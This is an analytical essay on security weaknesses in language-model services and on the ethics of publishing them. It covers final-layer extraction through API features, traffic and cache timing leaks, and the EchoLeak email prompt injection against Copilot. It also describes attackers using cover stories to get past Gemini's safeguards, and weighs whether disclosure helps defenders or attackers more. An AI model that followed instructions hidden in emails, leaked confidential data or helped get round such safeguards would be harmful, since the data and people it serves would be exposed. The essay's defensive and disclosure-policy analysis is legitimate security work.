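Before a language model chooses a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. The final layer then turns these into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has *l* tokens, the final layer is a matrix **W** with *l* rows and *h* columns, and the scores for a prompt *p* are

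**z** = **W** · *g*(*p*)

where *g*(*p*) is the hidden state. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192.

Each list of scores is therefore long but contains only *h* independent pieces of information. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Every list of five scores is then a mixture of the same two columns of **W**. If two lists aren't multiples of each other, every other list is a combination of them. Someone who notices that a third list is such a combination learns that *h* is 2.

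The same reasoning works at full size. If the scores from *n* prompts form the columns of a matrix **Q**, and the hidden states form the columns of **H**, then

**Q** = **W** · **H**, so rank(**Q**) ≤ *h*

The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. It equals *h* if there are at least *h* sufficiently varied prompts and **W** has no redundant columns. Because computers round numbers, the researchers looked for the point where new columns contributed only rounding errors. For a public model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, this method gave 2,047.

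**Q** also reveals the final layer itself, but not exactly. For any invertible matrix **G**, the product (**W** · **G**) · (**G**⁻¹ · **H**) gives the same scores as **W** · **H**, so no one can tell from the scores which version the company uses.

The attacker needed a paid account and two API features. One let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (the "logit bias"), and the other showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Extracting the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost less than $20 in total. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the size of the hidden state, which cost up to $200 for one and $800 for the other. They estimated that extracting the whole final layer would cost about ten times as much.

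Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before they extracted any weights, and deleted the data afterwards. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and several that might be vulnerable to variants of the attack. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish the size of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google had both changed their APIs by the time the paper came out.

The paper lists possible repairs and their drawbacks for customers. A provider could remove the logit bias, but developers use it to control what a model writes. Letting customers forbid certain tokens instead would preserve some of those uses and still stop the attack. Adding noise to the scores would make them less useful to everyone. A query limit based on the size of the hidden state would reveal that size.

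A provider could also refuse requests that use both features at once. This would make the attack about ten times as expensive without preventing it. If extracting the whole layer would have cost $2,000, it would now cost roughly $20,000, which a competitor could easily afford. A competitor might still decide against it, because Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model.

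### Leaks through traffic and timing

The café Wi-Fi operator in the shop's threat model can't read an encrypted chat but can see the size and timing of its packets. Chat services often send a reply one token or a few at a time as the model writes it, and a longer token makes a larger packet. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to guess the text from the token lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's replies and worked out the topic of 55%. Many vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had this weakness.

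In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to identify the topic of a conversation, but they tested 28 models. They also made the task realistic by assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For many of the models, every conversation they flagged as being about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, was about that topic, and they caught 5% to 20% of such conversations. If a network carried a million chats, about 100 of them on the topic, an observer with those results, such as a government monitoring its citizens' traffic, would identify 5 to 20 people and accuse nobody wrongly.

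A service can send tokens in batches, add random padding to each packet, or mix in dummy packets. If it sends five tokens at a time, an observer of a 300-token reply sees 60 sizes instead of 300, and many different groups of tokens could add up to each size. Batching makes the text arrive in bursts, while padding and dummy packets use more bandwidth. McDonald and Bar Or found that each measure made the attack less effective but none gave complete protection. Holding back the whole reply and padding it to a standard length would hide much more, but customers would have to wait for it.

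Caching causes a different timing leak. A provider can store the work its model has done on a prompt so that the next request with the same text runs faster. If customers share the cache, one customer can tell from a fast reply that somebody else recently sent the same text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used statistical tests to look for caches shared across users and found them at seven providers, including OpenAI.

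Giving each customer a separate cache closes the leak between customers, but the provider has to repeat some computation. Timing can still reveal other information. Gu and colleagues also used cache timings to infer the type of architecture behind OpenAI's embedding model, and a customer could probably do that with a private cache.

### EchoLeak and prompt injection through documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions by searching their emails and files. The hostile-email flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is also known as EchoLeak. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how a stranger could exploit it by sending an employee one email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the instructions could make Copilot put confidential data into a web request that reached the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

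The attack got past Copilot's classifier for injected instructions, its filter on links in answers, and its list of approved sites that its web page could contact. Researchers at Aim Security reported the attack in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April, deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim published its findings. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

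The disclosure went well, but similar flaws have appeared before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one in the same product, which was found in February 2024, fixed that July, and required the victim to click a link. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, records another, CVE-2026-42824. The security company Varonis found it and called it SearchLeak, and it also needed one click, according to CERT.UG's *Microsoft 365 Copilot "SearchLeak" One-Click Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection Now Patched*. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes what seems to be another Varonis finding, which Microsoft patched in August.

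Microsoft (2025) says that it repairs both the reported problem and the general class it belongs to, including variants. The later flaws don't disprove this, because they may have used quite different routes, and more researchers may now be looking for flaws. But they suggest that nobody has a complete list of the routes. *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* (McCann, 2026) describes the broader security problem as unresolved even after the June patch.

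### Why prompt injection is harder to repair

The table compares what each repair takes away from ordinary users and what it leaves for attackers.

| Finding | Attacker's access and cost | Main repair | What ordinary users lose | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Queries; $200 | Filter on inputs | Almost nothing | The memorised text |
| Final layer | Paid API account; from a few dollars to an estimated $8,000 | Limits on API features | Some control over the output | Slower, more expensive attacks |
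| Traffic and timing | A place on the network, or a customer account for caches | Padding and batching; separate caches | Some speed and bandwidth | Weaker clues about topics |
| Injection through documents | One email, once somebody has found an attack | Limits on what the model can reach and send | Some of the answers they bought the assistant for | A model that still follows some hostile text |

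The repairs for the final layer and the traffic leaks are clearer because the information escapes through something the provider controls and most customers don't need. The provider can also measure the improvement, for example by checking how often an observer still guesses the topic. With ChatGPT, the exploit was easy to recognise, but the vulnerability behind it was as hard to remove as anything in the table.

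An office assistant has to read emails from strangers, and a request such as "please send me the latest figures" may be harmless in one email and an attack in another. In Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks*, an employee calls this "a fundamental trade-off", because assistants are not much use to companies unless they are connected to company documents.

Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Filters, retraining and markers around untrusted text are probabilistic. Permissions can be deterministic, because ordinary code enforces them whatever the model writes. Microsoft therefore assumes that some injections will succeed, and tries to design its products so that those injections do no harm.

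EchoLeak needed hostile text, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Removing any one of these stops the leak, even if the model still obeys the email. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon removed the way to send data out of its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links. David Brauchler of the security company NCC Group proposes the more general rule that a model should not have access to untrusted data and trusted functions at the same time. The shop's redesign follows this rule, since the model that reads emails can't call the refund tool.

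A deterministic defence guarantees only what its rule covers. Copilot's list of approved sites was supposed to stop data from reaching strangers, but it included a Microsoft service that forwarded requests to other sites. Reddy and Gujral expect that stricter control of outgoing requests would block attacks of this type, and that separating untrusted text would not be enough by itself. They ran no experiments, so these are informed guesses.

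Limited privileges also don't prevent every harm. An email that can't trigger a refund might still make the assistant leave a complaint out of its daily summary. Asking a person to approve each risky action helps, but someone who approves 60 refunds in a morning will probably stop reading the requests. And the limits make the product less useful. If Copilot used only internal documents by default, as Reddy and Gujral suggest, an employee would have to ask specifically for a supplier's email to be included.

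### Replaying the attack and its variants

The shop's team chooses the redesign and adds a filter so that fewer hostile emails reach staff. It then sends the tester's successful email, which had worked in 6 of 20 attempts, to a copy of the repaired system. If the repair had changed nothing, the chance that 20 more attempts would all fail would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The team should record whether the model tried to start a refund as well as whether any money moved. If the model still tries every time, only the code is blocking the refunds, and a mistake in the code would bring the problem back.

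A replay should cover every way into the system. After the ChatGPT paper appeared, a journalist at The Decoder tried the published technique on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's own API. *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that the model still broke down into random text through Microsoft's cloud, but not through OpenAI's API. The journalist couldn't confirm that the text came from the training data. The shop should send its test emails in all three languages, and try the same instructions in the chat window and a product description.

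When a replay fails, an outsider may not know why. *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* reports that Dark Reading tried some of the published prompts without success and could not tell whether OpenAI had repaired the cause. Microsoft has said that several reported Copilot behaviours no longer reproduce, which is encouraging but does not show whether their causes were repaired. A vendor can help by telling whoever reported the vulnerability what kind of repair it made, so that they know which variants to try.

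Testing variants of the original exploit shows whether the repair covers more than that exploit. Suppose the tester writes 60 new emails with the same aim, gives 40 to the developers and keeps 20 back. If the improved filter catches 39 of the 40 but only 11 of the 20, the developers have fitted it to the examples they saw. OpenAI's first filter might have done better if somebody had tested it on a few variants before release.

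### An attacker who knows the repair

The next tester should know exactly how the repair works and have time to attack it. Testers who adapt their attacks to a published defence have often got past it, even when it had stopped every attack its designers tried. For the shop, this means showing the tester the filter's rules and the refund code, then giving her a week and a fixed number of emails. A useful result would be "no wrongful payment in 2,000 emails, although 140 got past the filter". From this, the team would learn that the filter is weak but that the shop doesn't rely on it to prevent wrongful payments.

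A company with more resources can invite the public to attack its system. Microsoft ran a contest in which more than 800 people attacked its defences against prompt injection, and it released the 370,000 prompts they wrote. Other companies can use these prompts as a starting set of variants, but a defence that stops them all has been tested only against attacks designed for a different system.

### What the repair costs ordinary users

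Every repair can break something that used to work. The translation defence of 2020 made honest customers' translations slightly worse, and the new classifier on Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding requests. The shop's filter will probably block some ordinary customer messages, such as "ignore my last email, I'd like a refund after all".

To estimate how often the filter holds back genuine emails, the team can run it on 500 of them from last year. If it wrongly holds back five, the observed rate is 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%. At 3,000 emails a month, the filter would wrongly hold back between about 13 and 70 customer emails. The team should run the test separately for each language, because a filter trained mostly on English may wrongly hold back a larger share of French emails.

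### Regression tests and live traffic

A team repeats a regression test after every change to check that an old fault hasn't come back. The shop needs to run the test whenever it edits the system prompt, changes the filter or gets a new version of the model. The test needs about 100 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of catching an attack that works 3% of the time.

Reddy and Gujral recommend turning every failure into both a regression test and training data. The team should use different examples for each purpose, because once a model has trained on a particular hostile email, its success on that email is weak evidence of how it will handle the next one. The test set contains attacks that may still work on other companies' systems, so the shop should store it as carefully as the original report.

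After the tool is back in use, the refund code can log every request it refuses. If refusals rise from two to 50 a week, somebody has probably found a wording that fools the model, and the team can study it before it causes any loss. Some leaks won't appear in the customer's logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, in which a hostile email could make the tool send out private data from a connected inbox. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network, and only OpenAI was well placed to notice the leak.

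The shop should also repeat the traffic-guessing test from its threat model whenever the provider changes how it sends replies.

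## Does publishing attacks help defenders or attackers more?

The camping shop's new refund code blocks the hostile email, but other businesses that rent the same model may still pay refunds in response to it. If the tester publishes the email on 1 June, some of those businesses will use it to test their own assistants, and some thieves will use it to collect refunds. The debate over publication is mostly about which group gains more.

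Computer security specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to work out when each saying is right by considering separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, which the table applies to language systems.

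| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source: a fault that thieves already exploit but most businesses haven't noticed | Public domain: the fact that chat assistants sometimes obey instructions in emails |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing: a working attack that other businesses need for their own tests | Military: a working attack on a model that nobody can repair |

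Swire also explained why secrecy tends to protect computers less well than military bases. A hidden defence works best against the first attack. Attackers can often probe software many times with little effort and learn from each attempt, and the same is true of a chat assistant.

He didn't conclude that disclosure always helps defenders more than attackers. The open-source view assumes that disclosure tells attackers little, improves defences, and spreads those defences to others who need them. In practice, at least one of these assumptions often fails.

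### Whether attackers already know

Researchers who publish attacks often argue that attackers could find them anyway. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington made this argument for publishing Grover, a model designed to write fake news articles. After OpenAI held back the weights of its larger GPT-2 models, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that a malicious person could do the same. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) trace this reasoning to earlier debates about software vulnerabilities and doubt that it carries over to AI.

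Shevlane and Dafoe object that attackers differ a lot in skill. A government agency may employ people who can discover an attack, while some criminals couldn't use one even with instructions. Publication most helps the people in between, who can apply an attack but couldn't have discovered it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Working code and ready-made inputs, such as the universal phrases of 2020, extend it to less skilled people.

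Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they'd like the whole field to make. That is a good rule for setting a field's customs, but it is less useful to a tester who knows that a rival's paper comes out in a few days, because staying silent would protect people only until then.

Swire compared the belief that attackers already know everything to the strongest form of the efficient market hypothesis, in which share prices reflect even private information. A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog disagreed, suggesting that the open-source view requires only that attackers know enough. This weaker claim is easier to defend for jailbreaks, because someone who already has a working jailbreak gains little from a second one, at least until the vendor blocks the first.

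Records that the security company Symantec collected from 11 million computers between 2008 and 2012 give some support to both sides. They show that attackers exploited 18 vulnerabilities, mostly in Microsoft and Adobe products, for an average of 312 days before the public knew about them. But they used 15 of the 18 against fewer than 1,000 of the computers, and the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after disclosure.

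The largest increases probably overstate the effect of publication. The records use different measures before and after disclosure: downloads of hostile files before, and detections by anti-virus software after. A growing outbreak may also have prompted some of the disclosures. The records cover only vulnerabilities that attackers had found for themselves, so they can't show how often attackers already know about a newly published one. Still, increases of this size are hard to reconcile with the claim that publication doesn't help attackers.

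### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

A vendor that hears about a weakness privately can delay the repair without its customers finding out, so publication gives it a reason to hurry. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance of a repair is the same every day, an average wait of 120 days would fall to about 48.

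But a vendor can't fix a published weakness if no repair exists. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) gives four reasons why a vendor may not fix a machine-learning weakness it knows about. A complete repair may not exist, or retraining may cost too much. The repair may also make the model perform worse, or protect against one attack while exposing the model to another.

OpenAI once noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. In a competition to protect image classifiers from subtly altered pictures, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Bad publicity might persuade a vendor to pay for retraining, but few customers would welcome a defence that makes a model less accurate and still often fails.

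Public jailbreaks have not always been fixed quickly. Shen, Backes and colleagues (2024) studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI could have found these prompts as easily as anyone else. Providers have added many filters since then, so the result may not describe current models.

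The recovery of training text from ChatGPT is harder to interpret. OpenAI had the draft paper for three months and began to filter the inputs around the time of publication, which fits the idea that publicity speeds up repairs. But when Dropbox's researchers privately reported a variant, OpenAI extended the filter to cover it within five days. OpenAI may have acted faster the second time because the original attack was already public, or because extending a filter is easier than designing one.

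Vendors can also have commercial reasons to prefer secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* extends Swire's 2004 model to include competition. When a provider asks a tester for another three months, the tester usually can't tell whether it needs the time or wants to avoid bad headlines before a product launch.

Public pressure can produce bad responses as well as quick ones. Simon Willison quotes the security researcher Kate Moussouris, who criticised the export controls on Fable 5 because defenders need models that can find and fix bugs.

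### Whether users can protect themselves

Even if the vendor does nothing, customers who know about a weakness can change how they use the product. A business that reads about the refund email can take the refund tool away from its assistant. Lohn and Hoffman expect customers to take on more of this work because vendors often can't secure machine-learning systems themselves.

Lohn and Hoffman compare a model with an unrepaired weakness to old software that its maker no longer supports. Britain's National Health Service was particularly exposed to the 2017 WannaCry attack because it relied on old Windows XP computers that had no patch for a known vulnerability. The British government doesn't disclose the vulnerabilities it finds in unsupported or inherently vulnerable software, on the grounds that fixing a single one brings no security benefit. Lohn and Hoffman warn that if the government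 treated machine learning the same way, many users would never learn what risks they were taking.

Shevlane and Dafoe also believe that AI weaknesses are often hard to repair, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Publishing a weakness helps defenders less if nobody can repair it. They compare this to a researcher's 2003 discovery of how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using a master key, which would be burdensome for a hotel or an office block. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

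Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is mainly about people who misuse AI, such as the criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. A business can change a refund tool much more easily, so the argument is weaker for attacks that ordinary code can block. It applies better to a translation service, where a customer who can't read the other language won't notice that a hostile phrase has deleted half a message. They also leave out benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, and accept that these could outweigh the harm.

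The answer depends largely on whether people download the model or use it through a provider. Swire found that disclosure helps defenders more when a product has many outside users, nobody can contact only the honest ones, and no authority can make them all adopt a defence. With a hosted model, the finder can tell the provider privately, and the provider can protect everyone. A downloadable model may have thousands of operators whom the finder can't identify, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them. But many of them will never update their copies, and attackers can read the warning too.

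Lohn and Hoffman want vulnerability disclosures to include a working attack more often. Businesses adapt models to their own data, so a weakness in one version may be missing from another. Checking a version number therefore isn't enough, and a security team may have to try the attack on its own model. Lohn and Hoffman consider publishing working attacks fairly safe because machine-learning attacks are often unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from image recognition could fail if the system detects the launcher in a single frame taken from the wrong angle.

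That example is a poor guide to attacks on language systems. An attacker can copy a prompt exactly and send it repeatedly, and the refund email was profitable even though it worked only 3% of the time. Lohn and Hoffman are probably right that businesses need working attacks for their tests, but a business can get them privately from the finder or a coordinator.

### Whether defences need public attacks

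Designers are often too confident in a defence until somebody else attacks it, as with the published defences that researchers broke in 2018. Public attacks also let outsiders test competing defences on the same inputs. Without public attacks, a customer choosing between two chat assistants has to trust each vendor's description of its own tests.

Publishing a defence can help attackers too. Grover's designers built a detector for the fake articles their model wrote. When they used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they then trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

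Even people who accept that defenders need public attacks may doubt the need for many more. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers teach researchers very little. He compares them to entries in the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed to label a fixed set of photographs most accurately. A typical paper takes a known trick, such as asking the model to play a role, and raises its success rate by a few percentage points. He notes that researchers still test defences with GCG, an early automated jailbreak, rather than with its slightly better successors.

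He thinks a jailbreak paper is worth writing if it breaks a defence that people claim is robust, reveals a new kind of vulnerability, or examines a new kind of system, such as an agent. Another fictional scenario or way of encoding a request doesn't qualify. A small change that gets an old attack past a patch doesn't either, since researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place.

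The Dropbox researchers' variant would probably fail Rando's last test, yet it led OpenAI to improve its filter. Rando is asking what a paper teaches other researchers, but the better filter helped ChatGPT's users even if researchers learned nothing. A private report was enough to prompt this improvement, so a finding can be worth reporting even when it doesn't merit a paper.

Rando also collected replies to his argument. Some colleagues said researchers are poor judges of their own papers' importance, so reviewers should help decide. Others said routine papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. He largely agrees with the second point but would rather newcomers started on more promising problems.

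He also considers the reply that systems are getting more robust. He accepts that they are in practice, but thinks most of the progress comes from companies hiding complex systems from view, and that every system has still been broken somehow. More evidence of progress has appeared since he wrote, including FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

If Rando is right, most jailbreak papers do little to help defenders, but they don't necessarily help attackers much. A paper on a slightly better version of a well-known trick may make hardly any difference to either.

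### A model with invented numbers

Publishing a weakness can lead to more attacks even when it makes the vendor repair it sooner. Suppose attackers make two attacks a day while a finding is private and 40 a day once it is public. The vendor takes 120 days to repair the weakness after a private report, but only 20 days after publication. There are then 2 × 120 = 240 attacks before the repair if the report is private, and 40 × 20 = 800 if it is published. If the vendor can't repair the weakness within a year, the totals for that year are 730 and 14,600.

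Call the private rate of attack *r*₀ and the time to repair after a private report *t*₀. Call the corresponding figures after publication *r*₁ and *t*₁. Publication leads to fewer attacks only if

*r*₁ × *t*₁ < *r*₀ × *t*₀, or equivalently *r*₁/*r*₀ < *t*₀/*t*₁

Publication helps defenders more than attackers only if it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it increases the attacks. In the example, the repair is six times as fast, but the attacks are 20 times as frequent.

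| Change to the example | Attacks if private | Attacks if published | Fewer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 240 | 800 | Private |
| Repair takes 5 days after publication | 240 | 200 | Published |
| Repair takes 48 days after publication | 240 | 1,920 | Private |
| Repair takes 300 days after a private report | 600 | 800 | Private |
| Attackers already make 10 attacks a day in private | 1,200 | 800 | Published |
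| Publication raises attacks only to 10 a day | 240 | 200 | Published |
| No repair within a year | 730 | 14,600 | Private |
| No repair, and attackers already make 10 attacks a day | 3,650 | 14,600 | Private |

When a repair is possible, changing any one of the four numbers by a factor of more than about 3.3 (800 divided by 240) can reverse the answer. The private rate seems the most likely to be that far off, because a finder can't see what attackers are doing in secret. The true figure might be zero or 50 a day. Publication leads to fewer attacks if the rate is above about 6.7 a day, but it can only add attacks if the rate is zero.

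Faster repair is less likely to reverse the answer, because the vendor would have to finish within six days of publication, 20 times as fast as after a private report. The table's figure of 48 days comes from applying Arora and colleagues' result to a wait of 120 days, and it makes publication look worse than the original example does.

If no repair is possible, publication could reduce successful attacks only by helping users protect themselves. Even if attackers were already making 40 attacks a day, publication would otherwise leave the total unchanged. With the original rates, a public warning would have to stop more than 95% of attacks to make up for the increase, or more than 70% if the vendor repairs the weakness within 20 days.

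The calculation also treats all attacks as equally harmful. People who found a weakness themselves may choose their targets carefully, while those who copy a published attack may try it on anyone. If each of the two daily attacks by people who already knew does ten times as much harm as a copied one, the private report leads to 2 × 10 × 120 = 2,400 units of harm and publication to (2 × 10 + 38) × 20 = 1,160. Publication does less harm overall whenever attacks by people who already knew are more than 3.8 times as harmful as copied ones.

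Downloaded copies strengthen the case against publication. Suppose a tenth of the attacks target copies that nobody will ever update. After immediate publication, the four attacks a day on these copies would continue for the other 345 days of the year, adding 1,380 to the original 800 for a total of 2,180. If the finding stayed private all year, there would be 289 attacks. If the finder told the vendor first and published on the day of the repair, there would be 1,220. Even if the vendor repaired its own service instantly, publication would lead to 1,460 attacks on the copies over the year.

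These totals exclude what other defenders learn. In the original example, publication causes 560 extra attacks, but it would still be worthwhile if it led to a defence that prevented more than 560 equally harmful attacks on other systems. Publishing a new kind of attack might well lead to such a defence, but publishing one more role-playing jailbreak probably wouldn't.

### What attackers do with published attacks

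There is good evidence that attackers use published information about ordinary software vulnerabilities, and that language models now help them do it. Google reported in February 2026 that government-backed attackers were using Gemini to research publicly known vulnerabilities. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks it would be impractical to manage such a large collection of exploits without AI.

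Old reports can become useful to attackers again. Google saw attackers experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 vulnerability reports that the Chinese bug bounty platform WooYun had gathered between 2010 and 2016. Somebody had packaged a summary of the reports as an add-on for Claude, to help it find similar faults in new code. The reports' writers could hardly have foreseen this use. A finder who judges a publication harmless because few attackers could apply it today may be wrong in a few years.

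AI also makes it easier for attackers to find weaknesses themselves. In the same report, Google described an attacker who had an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability. It believes AI helped to develop the exploit, and this was the first such case it had identified. If this becomes common, attackers will more often know about a weakness before anyone publishes it, which strengthens the case for publication. But AI also helps less skilled attackers to use what they read, which makes publishing riskier. Google's report doesn't show which effect is larger.

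There is less evidence that attackers use published jailbreaks. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in November 2025 that up to January 2025 attackers had used Gemini mostly to be more productive. Google's analysis from January 2025 also described a handful of attackers who pasted publicly available jailbreak prompts into Gemini with small changes, without success. This is direct evidence that some attackers try published prompts, but also that a provider can block well-known ones.

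The successful methods Google has described since then are often simple cover stories. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that some attackers claimed to be students in capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into practice systems. Others told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. An attacker could have found either idea in a research paper or a forum, but could also have thought of it in a few minutes. Anthropic's account of the laboratory that tried to obtain Claude's full reasoning describes a much more systematic search.

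The clearest sign that published text attacks reach criminals is FRUITSHELL, publicly available malware for controlling someone else's computer remotely. Google reported in November 2025 that attackers had used it. The malware contains prompts meant to get it past security tools that use language models. Attackers who downloaded it also got the prompts, and didn't need to understand them. However, the report that attackers used FRUITSHELL doesn't show that the prompts worked.

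Criminals can also pay others to find jailbreaks. Google's February report describes an underground market for such services. If one seller reads a new paper and builds its method into a product, hundreds of customers can use the method without having heard of the paper. Counting the attackers who paste published prompts into a chatbot would miss these customers.

Companies' threat reports are also limited to the misuse a company noticed. An old prompt from a public forum is easy to recognise, while a new method that works may leave nothing suspicious in the logs, so the reports could exaggerate how much attackers rely on crude or published methods. The reports also leave out attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because that use doesn't appear in any provider's logs.

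### Applying the software evidence to language models

The studies of ordinary software are useful mainly because they measured what happened after disclosure, but their figures don't transfer directly to language models. Some of the attacks in Symantec's records continued for years, partly because people are slow to install patches. The provider of a hosted model can protect all its users on the same day, so attacks may stop working much sooner after publication. Attacks could keep working for longer than those on ordinary software if the weakness has no full repair or if people have downloaded the model.

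Arora and colleagues' result is also difficult to apply to language models. A software patch usually removes the fault, so its release date is a reasonable measure of the repair date. But a language-model provider can, within days, release a filter that blocks little more than the published wording. If researchers counted that filter as a repair, publicity would appear to produce fast repairs. A fairer study would also measure how long variants of the attack kept working.

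Nobody seems to have published the corresponding figures for language systems. Researchers would need to know how often attackers used a jailbreak before and after its publication, and how much harm each successful use did. They would also need to know how long vendors took to fix similar weaknesses with and without publicity. Simply comparing those repair times could mislead them, because finders may be more likely to publish when a vendor is already slow.

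Providers could estimate the most important of these numbers. After a researcher publishes an attack, the provider could search its old logs for earlier uses of the same method, as far back as its privacy rules allow, and then count uses in the months after publication. The earlier uses would give a lower limit on how often attackers used the method before it was published. If several providers did this for 50 published attacks and released only the totals, finders would have better estimates than they have now, and attackers would learn very little.

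## Choosing what to publish, when, and in how much detail

The tester who found the refund email can publish part of her finding on 1 June and leave out the email itself. She could say that shop assistants sometimes pay refunds on a stranger's instructions, report her success rate, and share the email's text only with businesses that need it to test their own systems. These parts help different people, and she can release them at different times.

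### The parts of a finding

| Part | How defenders gain from it | How attackers gain from it | What a reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the weakness exists | Customers can switch off the feature | A reason to start looking | Any claim to review |
| Affected systems and versions | Businesses learn whether they are exposed | A list of targets | A way to judge how general the finding is |
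| Success rates | Teams can rank it against other threats | A guide to whether it's worth trying | Evidence that it was more than luck |
| Mechanism | Developers can design a repair that covers variants | Sometimes enough to write their own version | A way to judge whether a repair deals with the cause |
| Example outputs | Vendors can judge the harm | Sometimes the harmful information itself | Evidence that the "successes" were harmful |
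| Working inputs | Teams can test their repairs | An attack they can paste | The chance to repeat the test |
| Code that runs and scores the attack | Businesses can test many systems quickly | Automation | The chance to find mistakes in the measurements |
| Automated search method | Researchers can test defences against fresh attacks | New inputs when a vendor blocks the old ones | A check on how much effort the attack took |

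The hardest decision is how much to say about the mechanism. Wallace and colleagues could have reported that a certain phrase made Bing drop the text after it, and nobody could have guessed the phrase from that. But if a jailbreak consists of a way of wording requests, a one-sentence description may be enough for a reader to write a working version.

Withholding a working exploit protects people most when the exploit takes significant effort to recreate. In November 2026 the security company Calif published an account of a Java vulnerability after news of it had leaked. It withheld its exploits for particular applications, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Each application needs its own set-up, so an attacker who reads the account still has to work out how to exploit each one.

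### A date or a repair

An embargo can end when the vendor fixes the fault or on a set date. In its bounty programme, Google waits for the fix. According to its *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish any report submitted after 1 December 2026 that earns at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after the fix. The finder can first propose edits to remove sensitive content.

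An embargo that lasts until the vendor repairs the fault may never end, and some vendors have a reason not to make the repair. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the security company LayerX told Anthropic about a way past Claude's safeguards that was still open weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks.

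Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, uses deadlines to decide when to publish. It used to give vendors 90 days to repair a vulnerability. If they met that deadline, it waited 30 days after the repair so that users could install it. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vulnerability that the vendor repaired on day 47 became public on day 77.

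In November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the vulnerability, and it plans to cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that language models let attackers work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret after a patch gives users a false sense of safety. With a fixed date, the team also avoids long arguments about whether a patch counts as a fix.

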